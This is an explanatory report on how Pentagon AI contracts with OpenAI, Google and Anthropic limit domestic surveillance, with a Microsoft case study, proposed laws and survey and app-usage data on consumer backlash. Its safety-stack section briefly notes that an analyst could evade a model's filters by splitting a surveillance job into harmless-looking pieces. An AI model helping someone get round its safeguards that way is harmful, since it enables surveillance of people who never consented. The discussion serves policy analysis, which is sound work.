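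Companies have safer ways to coordinate. They can generally lobby Congress together for a law that binds them all, and each can independently publish its own limits. The Pentagon could also offer every company the same restrictions. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon planned a working group with AI and cloud companies to discuss privacy and other issues. That might produce shared safeguards, but the Pentagon is the customer and is unlikely to organise companies to refuse its work.

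### If China would do it anyway

People make the same argument about countries. If the United States does not build powerful surveillance AI, they say, China will, so American restraint would achieve nothing. The game above can apply here too, since each country may gain by building the technology whatever the other does, even if both would be safer if neither built it.

Countries have no legislature above them to impose a shared limit, so they would need a treaty and some way to check that everyone obeyed it. Checking compliance is difficult even for weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly continued a huge programme. Inspectors would find it even harder to tell what an AI model in a data centre was searching for. The United States therefore has a good reason not to give up AI for foreign intelligence based on a promise from China.

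That a competitor would do the work anyway is a poor reason to watch Americans. China's monitoring of its own population does not replace American surveillance, so if no American agency profiles the whole population, Americans escape that intrusion entirely. China may also spy on Americans, and a defender of mass surveillance could argue that profiling everyone would help expose Chinese agents. But that is a claim about usefulness, and the government would still have to show that narrower methods could not expose them.

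The appeal to China also conflicts with the claim that a domestic competitor would take the contract. One company's refusal would seriously weaken the United States against China only if no American rival could do the work just as well. In Anthropic's case, Michael said in September that the Pentagon's move to other suppliers had "been great".

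## Can a contract keep a company's technology out of domestic surveillance?

OpenAI and Google both promise that the Pentagon will not use their models for mass surveillance of Americans, and both their contracts include some version of that promise. The value of such a clause depends on its exact wording, whether the company would notice a breach, and what the company could do about it. Microsoft faced a breach in 2025, when it learned what an Israeli intelligence unit was storing on its servers.

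### Four versions of one promise

OpenAI published only excerpts from its contract. Google's wording comes from the news site The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic's limit appears in court records as a short prohibition. The terms of xAI's classified work are not public, except for its acceptance of "all lawful use".

| | Limit on domestic surveillance | Data bought from brokers | Control of safety settings |
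|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prohibition | No mass surveillance of Americans | Covered, in Anthropic's view | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it after delivery |
| OpenAI, 28 February 2026 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information" | Not mentioned | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2 March 2026 | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Covered if the tracking is "deliberate" | OpenAI |
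| Google, April 2026 | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Not mentioned in the reported text | Google must help change them on request |

Anthropic's version of the limit is the bluntest, though Amodei did not define "mass" in his statement. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the real difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is who interprets the limit, because the Pentagon interprets the laws and policies that OpenAI's contract cites.

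The Pentagon reportedly offered to respect Anthropic's red lines "as appropriate", according to EFF, a digital rights group. The *Atlantic* reported that the Pentagon later agreed to drop those words but still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, such as their search histories and movements, and that the talks then failed. If that is right, the two sides disagreed about a particular use the Pentagon had in mind, and the contract's wording mattered a great deal.

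### What each phrase would stop

Suppose the Pentagon buys location records from phones near the Mexican border and uses an AI model to identify owners who might be smuggling for a cartel. Most of the owners are Americans with no connection to any cartel.

OpenAI's February text would probably not have prevented this. It restricted the handling of "private information", and the Pentagon could argue that records sold openly are not private. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reports that the wording would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs". The ban on "unconstrained" monitoring added little, since a search that needs a supervisor's signature is already constrained. The text would have been more useful against an analyst who read Americans' intercepted emails with no foreign intelligence purpose, but that was already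 illegal.

Altman went back to Michael to fix this, and the March amendment covers the "use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is the strongest phrase in any of the published terms. An officer who bought a named American's location history to follow her would violate the amendment. The word "identifiable" probably also covers records without names, because a phone's movements usually reveal its owner.

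But the amendment prohibits only surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate". In the border case, the Pentagon could say that it intended to find foreign smugglers and that the Americans' records were collected along with theirs. US intelligence agencies have long made this argument about the Americans whose messages they collect under Section 702. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a real case in which US Special Operations Command bought location records generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of them were American, the military received the location records of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

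In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". Officials have relied on such words before. In March 2013 Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Snowden's leaks exposed the phone records programme three months later.

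Some qualifier is still necessary. If an analyst used the model to translate a foreign spy's emails and one turned out to be from an American, it would be silly to call that a breach. Tillipman suggests a better way to deal with such accidents, which is to define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable ones, or to have special procedures for handling them.

The words "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" raise a different problem, because the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would use the word "surveillance" for building files on private citizens from government and commercial databases. (He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) The Pentagon might also argue that tracking and monitoring take place over time, so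 a single question, such as who visited a certain mosque last Friday, is neither. OpenAI could answer that the amendment mentions the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement.

Lawyers disagree most about the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which opens the amendment. It could mean that the ban fits with existing law, or that the ban goes only as far as existing law does. On the second reading, the ban would stop nothing that is currently legal, including the border search. Tillipman thinks the structure of the contract favours this reading. However, courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect, and the sentence about purchased data would have little purpose if the Pentagon had promised only to obey the law.

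The published excerpts only partly support OpenAI's claim that its contract locks in the law as it stands today. They give the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which identifies a particular version, but cite the surveillance laws only by name. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, OpenAI's national security lead said the company meant the law at the time of signing. An unpublished clause may settle the matter, but even then the contract would lock in laws that already let agencies buy data.

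OpenAI may not have understood that law well. Asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercial data at scale, the same executive, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". But the *New York Times* reported in 2021 that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying Americans' phone locations without warrants, with its lawyers' approval. A company that relies on the law to set its limits needs to know what its customer thinks the law allows.

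Google's wording is weaker still because it says "should not", which is advice, rather than "shall not", which would impose a duty. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the Pentagon could follow Google's advice fully and still run the border search, as long as an officer supervised it.

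Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who defended providing access to its commercial models under "industry-standard practices and terms" as a responsible approach. The Pentagon says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. If so, accepting a firm "shall not" in the contract would have made very little difference to it, except that it objects in principle to suppliers setting limits.

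### OpenAI's other safeguards

OpenAI argues that its agreement has four protections in addition to the wording. It says other AI companies had removed technical guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

**Cloud-only deployment** means the model runs in data centres and not on "edge" devices such as drones. This is a real obstacle to putting it inside an autonomous weapon, but much less of one to surveillance, because an agency would analyse millions of records in a data centre anyway. The main benefit for privacy is that OpenAI can keep running and updating its own filters, which it says will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic could not do this because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.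 OpenAI may therefore be more likely to notice a breach, even though Anthropic had the clearer prohibition.

**The safety stack** could block a forbidden request before the model carries it out, which no contract clause can do. But a request to match two lists of phone numbers looks much the same whether the numbers belong to Russian officers or Ohio residents, and its filters may have no way to tell where the lists came from. An analyst could also split the job into small tasks that each look harmless. To catch that, OpenAI would have to look for patterns across many requests.

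It is also unclear what happens if the filters block something legal. Tillipman points out that the contract allows "all lawful purposes" while OpenAI keeps control of its safety stack, and that the published text does not establish which prevails. Hegseth's January memo told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In March the General Services Administration proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies that would stop AI systems refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. Altman told his staff he hoped that good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That would depend on OpenAI's bargaining power, which is weaker now that the Pentagon has other suppliers.

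**Cleared staff** could notice things that filters miss. But a few engineers can hardly watch a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians, and their main job is to help its staff use the product. An engineer who saw the border search would need to know whom to tell, and secrecy rules might stop her from telling most of her colleagues about it.

**The right to terminate** is OpenAI's final protection. In an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government generally has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Those rules do not automatically apply to prototype agreements like the one OpenAI signed in 2025. OpenAI's rights therefore depend on the terms it negotiated, which it has not published. Termination also cannot undo surveillance that has already happened. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the government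 would have used its powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

Vague wording makes termination riskier. If OpenAI ended the contract over the border search and a judge later ruled that the search was not "deliberate" tracking, OpenAI might owe the government damages. Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk gives every supplier another reason to hesitate.

Laperruque thinks OpenAI's exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies is a meaningful restriction. But he asks whether the NSA could get another part of the Pentagon to run searches for it, or could use the model as part of a joint task force. Carson doubts that the contract contains the exclusion. OpenAI could answer him by publishing the clause.

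### What The Intercept's records show

In the records that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, the request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" appears in a contract version labelled P00003. OpenAI calls it an early draft that it rejected, and a Pentagon aide suggested that there might have been "some stray voltage or wires crossing". But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labelled a draft. It also obtained a document signed by both sides on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI could have rejected the earlier text and still accepted P00003 if the parties changed the text but kept the number.

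The Pentagon could have an innocent reason to want few refusals, since an army has to discuss weapons and violence and has no use for a model that won't. But refusals are also one of the main ways a safety stack blocks forbidden uses, so a supplier that promised to minimise them would be promising to weaken its own protection.

The version dated 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. That section may describe how OpenAI can check what the Pentagon does with its models. Biddle found no such section in the released documents for Google or xAI, but this is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

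Outsiders will probably not learn much more from ordinary public records, because agreements of this type, Poulson explains, are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that Congress and the public often cannot see whether military AI complies with legal limits, and that even the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor the systems properly because they are proprietary.

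### How Microsoft learned about Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was using it for this purpose. Since 2022 the unit had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said it aimed to record "a million calls an hour". Some said the recordings had helped officers prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

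By July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, although some of it may have belonged to units other than Unit 8200. The *Guardian* also reported that Unit 8200's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021 to discuss moving intelligence material to the cloud. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

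Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, after protests by employees, it announced that it had interviewed dozens of staff, reviewed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. But it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

The *Guardian*'s report led Microsoft to open a second review, with the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents, but not Unit 8200's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records showed how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which supported parts of the newspaper's account. Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had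 information Microsoft could not get, partly because of its privacy commitments.

On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of Unit 8200's cloud storage and AI services. It kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

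In November Microsoft gave its employees a new channel for reporting concerns about how customers use its technology, and promised stricter human rights checks before it signs sensitive contracts. In December the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate whether Microsoft had processed Palestinians' data unlawfully.

Microsoft enforced its limit without ending the whole relationship, which few companies have done with a military customer. But enforcement took about three years and depended on leaks to journalists, and the surveillance probably continued elsewhere. OpenAI would have an advantage in the same position if its filters can read prompts, as it claims. But American officials who leak classified information risk prison, so the press may be less able to help.

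### What a limit needs in order to work

A company needs to define clearly what it prohibits. A better clause than any of those above might ban using a model to combine or search records about people in the United States, however the government got them, unless an official has recorded a specific reason to examine each person. That would rule out the border search, since nobody has a reason to suspect most of the phone owners. It would still allow investigators to examine a known smuggler's contacts one at a time. If an American turned up unexpectedly in a search for a foreigner, the analyst would have to log the result and delete it unless there was a reason to keep it.

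It also needs **a way to detect breaches**. An auditor can check a random sample instead of reading every request. If one search in 1,000 broke the rule, checking 3,000 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, assuming the auditor could recognise it. If only one in 100,000 did, the chance with the same sample would fall to 3 percent. A single search might cover a million people, so the auditor should concentrate on searches that affect the most people. Billing records, which the company already keeps, may also provide a warning. Microsoft could see from Azure's billing records that the Israeli ministry was storing an unusual amount of data, even though it could not see what the data was.

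The auditor would need security clearance and should answer to neither the company nor the officials who run the searches. Ideally, the model's logs would also record where each dataset came from, since this may not be clear from the requests alone.

Finally, the company needs **a remedy less drastic than termination**. If its only option is to end a $200 million contract, it may do nothing about one improper search. A better contract would let it suspend one user or one function while an independent referee decides the dispute, much as Microsoft disabled some services and left others running. This would also partly address the Pentagon's fear of losing a model during a battle, because the company could suspend searches of Americans' records without affecting battlefield uses.

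Under the contract, an agency faces consequences for a misuse only if the wording covers it, the company detects it, and the company then acts. If each condition had a 50 percent chance of being met, given the ones before it, the agency would face consequences only one time in eight.

A single company would struggle to get such terms from the Pentagon, which rejected Anthropic's much simpler limit. Altman told his staff to expect at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

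### Limits set by law

Congress could impose the same limit on every supplier, so no company would lose business to a less scrupulous rival. Tillipman, like Abiri, wants public institutions to settle these questions.

Several Democrats proposed limits in 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), published by her office, describes a ban on three military uses of AI, including domestic mass surveillance. Senator Adam Schiff was drafting a similar bill that month, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which would restrict domestic surveillance and require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions". MeriTalk also reports on a bill that would protect whistleblowers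 and apply its restrictions when the Pentagon helps other federal agencies. This last provision matters because a ban that covered only searches the Pentagon runs for its own purposes might leave it free to run them for the immigration authorities.

A law can have the same gaps as a contract. In June Representative Valerie Foushee proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). It would stop the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or that would violate the Privacy Act, a 1974 law on the personal records agencies keep. The government holds that nobody needs a warrant to buy data, so the warrant test might well not cover the border search. The amendment's advantage over a contract is that federal officials who spend money Congress has forbidden them to spend can face discipline,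 and prosecution if they do it knowingly.

Another approach is to restrict the data rather than the AI. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many of the records they need a court order to demand. The Senate never voted on it. A law like that would have prevented the border search whichever model the Pentagon used, without a dispute over what "surveillance" means.

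New limits are most likely to become law through the annual defence bill, because Congress nearly always passes it. The previous year's version contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up the military's use of AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). In June Slotkin told NOTUS that the Senate committee's starting text included some limits, which she took as a sign of agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). In late November Congress was still working on the bill.

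Officials can also interpret a statute broadly in secret. Section 215 allowed the government to demand records "relevant to" an authorised investigation. The FISA court accepted that nearly everyone's phone records were relevant because a few might turn out to matter. The public did not learn of this interpretation until Snowden's leaks. Congress would therefore have to define its terms as carefully as a company would, and require agencies to report how they interpret them.

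A new law would take effect quickly, though. The eight companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon by May accepted "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. If Congress made it illegal to profile Americans from purchased data, that use would fall outside all eight agreements the same day, and no company would have to negotiate.

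## Do people trust and use a company less once its cooperation is known?

Customers can also put pressure on a company by leaving when they learn that it has helped a surveillance programme. A company that expected to lose many customers would have a financial reason to refuse the work, even if its contract and the law allowed it. But people's behaviour often doesn't match what they say about privacy, so measuring public trust, meaning people's willingness to rely on a company, requires both surveys and evidence of what customers do.

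Most of the evidence comes from two events. In June 2013 Snowden's leaks named nine internet companies that supplied data to the NSA through PRISM. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to a contract with the Pentagon within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic.

### What Americans said after the Snowden leaks

Americans were divided about the surveillance programmes at first, then became more critical. Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, cite polls by the non-partisan Pew Research Center. In July 2013, 50 percent approved of the programmes and 44 percent disapproved. By January 2014, 53 percent disapproved.

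*Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Rainie and Madden, 2015) reports a later Pew survey that asked 475 adults, between November 2014 and January 2015, whether they had changed their own behaviour. Of these, 87 percent had heard at least a little about the programmes. A quarter of that group said they had changed how they used email, search engines, phones or some other technology "somewhat" or "a great deal". That is 22 percent of all adults, with a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points for the full sample.

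The survey also asked about particular steps. The percentages below are of people who had heard of the programmes.

| What people said they had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed their privacy settings on social media to hide information from the government | 17% |
| Used social media less often | 15% |
| Avoided certain words in online messages | 13% |
| Avoided certain search terms | 11% |
| Used a search engine that keeps no search history | 10% |
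| Deleted a social media account | 8% |
| Started encrypting their email | 2% |
| Used Tor, which hides a person's location and browsing | 2% |

Most of these people could have remained customers of the same companies, and leaving was harder. More than half of those surveyed thought it would be difficult to find tools that would give them more privacy, and a few said they avoided such tools because using them might look suspicious.

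The survey is weaker evidence about trust in companies. Of those who had heard of the programmes, 61 percent said they had become less confident that the programmes served the public interest, but someone could lose confidence in the NSA without blaming Google.

### What people did online

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) used records of online behaviour, which don't depend on people's memories or honesty. The records covered searches on Microsoft's Bing search engine, visits to web pages about privacy, and the use of privacy tools. The paper compared the three weeks before 6 June 2013 with the 30 weeks after it, mostly for users in the United States.

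Preibusch found small effects that soon faded. In the first week after Snowden's disclosures, the share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points, or three users in every 100,000. In the week after Prince George was born in July 2013, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 0.41 points, more than a hundred times as much. Readership of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 percent but was back to normal by the second week. Tor gained up to 10 percent more American users, about 15,000 people, but only from the third week to the fifth. Its user numbers quadrupled in September, which Preibusch attributes to criminals misusing the network rather than to a delayed reaction to Snowden.

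People lost interest even though news coverage continued. Thirty weeks after the first story, Snowden's share of new web documents was 18 times what it had been on the first day. Searches for "privacy" rose more in two later weeks than they had in June, and those weeks coincided with reports that Facebook had removed a privacy setting and that Google had removed privacy features from Gmail and Android. Perhaps people look for help when a product they use changes, and not when they read about what a distant agency may be doing.

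Preibusch recorded the share of Bing's users who made each search, so his figures exclude anyone who had stopped using Bing. He did not count how many people left the companies named in the leaks, but other evidence suggests that few did. He says Facebook reported a fall in trust but no change in how often people used it. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, grew after the leaks, but its traffic was still only 0.4 percent of Google's at the end of 2013.

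### Staying but becoming more careful

Marthews and Tucker instead examined whether people stopped searching for subjects that might get them into trouble. They took 282 search terms from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, a list of embarrassing subjects, and Google's most popular searches of 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures that included how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend. The researchers then used Google's public data to compare searches in the United States and ten other countries before and after the leaks.

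Searches that the raters thought might cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 percent, and by more in the United States than elsewhere. American searches that might merely cause trouble with a friend did not fall significantly, which suggests that Americans were worried about the government rather than about privacy in general. Marthews and Tucker repeated the test for June 2012, when there had been no leak, and found no similar fall.

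The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Google publishes a relative index rather than the number of searches, and another paper cites Marthews and Tucker as finding a fall of 5 percent. Many of the terms also looked harmless. The government's list included "agriculture", and its terms scored an average of only 1.62 out of 5 for how likely they were to cause trouble with the government.

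*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) gives the lower figure. A chilling effect is when people avoid doing something lawful for fear of the consequences. Penney counted the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 30 percent in June 2013, or just under 25 percent without the article on Hamas, whose readership had risen sharply during two wars in Gaza. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 percent of its views at the same time, so roughly 10 percentage points of the smaller fall were specific to these articles.

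Penney also thinks the effect may have lasted. Before the leaks, the remaining 47 articles gained about 41,000 views a month, and afterwards they lost about 26,000 a month. But this change in trend was not statistically significant when he included the Hamas article. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have drawn extra readers to articles on terrorism just before the leaks, which would make the later fall look larger than it was. The evidence is therefore stronger for an immediate chilling effect than for a lasting one.

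These results are compatible with Preibusch's because a person can avoid a few searches and keep using the search engine. Suppose a million searches include 1,000 on sensitive subjects, and people stop making 100 of those. Sensitive searches fall by 10 percent, but total searches fall by only 0.01 percent, too little for Google to notice. People who avoid those searches also don't need to install Tor or read a privacy policy, so they would not appear in Preibusch's figures.

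Pew's survey fits this explanation. The 11 percent who said they avoided certain search terms amount to nearly 10 percent of all adults. If they had made such searches as often as other adults and then stopped completely, the total number of these searches would have fallen by about as much as Marthews and Tucker estimated. The match could be a coincidence, since the survey was small and came more than a year later. But one respondent did tell Pew, "I don't search some things that I might have before."

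### The boycott of ChatGPT

Customers reacted much more visibly in 2026. On Saturday 28 February, the day after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, Claude passed ChatGPT to top Apple's US app chart, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some social media users were urging others to drop ChatGPT.

The most widely quoted figure comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday to Saturday, compared with an average daily change of 9 percent over the previous 30 days.

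The 295 percent is a rise in the number of uninstalls, not the share of users who left. About four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. If one user in 2,000 had deleted it on Friday, for example, about four in 2,000 would have done so on Saturday. Lee does not give the number of uninstalls, so readers can't tell from the percentage alone how many customers OpenAI lost.

Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. OpenAI didn't announce its agreement until Friday night, so Friday's rise was probably a response to the news about Anthropic rather than a protest against OpenAI.

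Claude also started with a much smaller audience. Lee estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger, so if just 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but this left them only about 2 percent below the previous week, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend decline.

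### How long the effect lasted

By mid-March ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's US chart, and 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived. But the chart doesn't count deletions. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower report (Huang, 2026), shows that weekly uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked on 9–15 March at about three times their usual level. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, but ChatGPT's lead afterwards was much narrower than before.

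Data from another company, Apptopia, shows that Claude kept many of its new users. The table gives each app's share of daily US users among the seven largest chatbot apps, from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and its update a month later.

| App | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42% | 38.7% |
| Gemini (Google) | about 25% | about 25% |
| Grok (xAI) | 15.3% | 13.5% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | about 10% | about 10% |
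| Claude (Anthropic) | about 4% | 10% |

The pattern is consistent with a boycott. OpenAI and xAI had both accepted the "all lawful uses" clause for classified work by the end of February, and their apps lost share. Gemini's share held steady, and Google had not yet signed its classified contract. But the data cover only five apps over one month, and Apptopia thought Grok might simply have reached a plateau.

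ChatGPT was losing market share long before the boycott. Its share of the US app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026). Its share among the seven largest apps fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month between August and February, then by 3.3 points in March. If the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, the boycott accounts for less than one point of the March decline.

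Claude had other reasons to grow. Anthropic's advertisements during the Super Bowl in February raised its daily users by 11 percent, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Anthropic had also released a feature that let people import what another chatbot had remembered about them. The share of users who abandoned Claude had fallen from 55 percent in August to 36 percent in February. Apptopia concluded in its March brief that the app's success was "largely" due to a better product and advertising.

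That judgement came before most of the effect had appeared. Claude's daily US users rose 167 percent in March, and Apptopia's head of research then said the rise resembled "a step function, not a trend line". A sudden jump straight after the dispute is harder to attribute to a better product than steady growth would be. Even so, a week of headlines about the President's ban on the chatbot gave it a lot of free publicity, and some of the new users may have had no opinion on surveillance.

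Many people seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. In January, 58.3 percent of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT. Apptopia reported in June that the share had since risen and concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers, but Huang thought that many people who deleted ChatGPT had switched. Both could be partly right if the people who deleted ChatGPT were a small minority of Claude's new users.

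Any lasting damage to OpenAI was too small to show in these figures. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users worldwide in May, though Apptopia's June brief put its daily US users down 12 percent for the year. In June, according to Apptopia, the app's daily users fell 1.7 percent, but its US share rose for the first time in eleven months because its rivals did worse. Among consumers, Anthropic gained much more from the dispute than OpenAI lost.

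### Which government work people object to

People's views on surveillance depend heavily on whom the government is watching. In Pew's 2014–15 survey, 82 percent thought it acceptable for the government to monitor the communications of suspected terrorists, and 54 percent said the same of foreign citizens, but only 40 percent said so of ordinary Americans. However, 65 percent accepted monitoring someone who had searched for information on explosives and automatic weapons, so many people seem to care about the grounds for suspicion as well as nationality.

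Opinion can also shift with events. By late summer 2016, after several terrorist attacks, 49 percent of Americans worried more that anti-terrorism policies did not go far enough, while 33 percent worried more about civil liberties, according to Pew Research Center's *The state of privacy in post-Snowden America*.

Polls on the dispute over the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone show how much the wording of a question can matter. In February 2016 Pew asked 1,002 adults whether Apple should unlock the phone to help the FBI's investigation, and 51 percent said it should while 38 percent said it should not. Unlocking had the support of 56 percent of Republicans, 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of independents. iPhone owners were more sympathetic to Apple, with 47 percent in favour of unlocking and 43 percent against. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month asked whether people agreed with Apple's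 decision to oppose the court order, and 46 percent agreed while 35 percent disagreed.

A company could find public support for either choice in those polls. Pew's question emphasized a terrorism investigation, while the other emphasized a company resisting an order. Neither result shows whether anyone would have stopped buying iPhones.

The best evidence from outside the United States concerns military AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

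On average, people accepted most of these uses. The system that kills without human intervention had the least support in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. The best predictor of support was whether someone thought AI was good for society. People who favoured the use of military force were also more supportive.

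So military work alone probably does not alienate most of the public, though fully autonomous weapons, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused, are the most likely to do so. The survey is much less informative about the other refused use, surveillance of a country's own residents, which none of the six uses in the survey involved. Jungherr and colleagues also did not ask whether people would stop using a company's products, and they conducted their interviews in January, before the dispute led to a boycott.

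### Why the reaction was larger in 2026

Several differences between the two events could explain why customers reacted more strongly to OpenAI's contract than to PRISM.

| | Internet companies in 2013 | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Obeyed secret legal orders | Signed a contract it was free to decline |
| Alternatives | Most well-known rivals were also on the leaked list | Claude, whose maker had just refused |
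| Effort of switching | A new email address, or a network without one's friends | One download |
| What the public knew | Confusing reports that the companies disputed | Two rivals had made opposite choices in the same week |

The difficulty of switching was probably important. Someone who left Gmail in 2013 had to tell every contact and change the address on dozens of accounts, and someone who left Facebook lost touch with the people who stayed. Chatbot users can try a rival in a few minutes without losing touch with anyone.

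A visible alternative gives people a reason to make even that small effort. The leaked PRISM slides named Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple, so a customer would have gained nothing by switching among them. Smaller services existed, but the government could send orders to American ones too, as it did to Lavabit. In 2026, someone who objected to OpenAI's decision could choose a well-known competitor that had taken the opposite position at considerable cost.

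The dispute over OpenAI's contract was also easier to understand than the one over PRISM. People could tell which company had signed and which had refused without following the difficult legal details. PRISM's critics and defenders argued for a year about what "direct access" meant, and secrecy rules kept the companies from explaining themselves.

Two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed. Politics may also have contributed. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", so some people may have downloaded Claude to annoy him. Others may have cared about autonomous weapons, not surveillance.

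An experiment could separate these motives. Researchers could describe the same chatbot to everyone but randomly vary whether people are told that its maker had obeyed a court order, sold the government a general tool, or built a surveillance system. Each person could then choose a free subscription to that chatbot or a rival. These choices would be better evidence than people's statements about whether they would switch.

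### Does staying mean that customers agree?

Customers who stay with a company after a disclosure don't necessarily accept what it did. Some do, and several people told Pew that they had nothing to hide or that surveillance was a minor sacrifice for safety. But others had stayed because changing wasn't worth the effort, or because they forgot that anyone might be watching.

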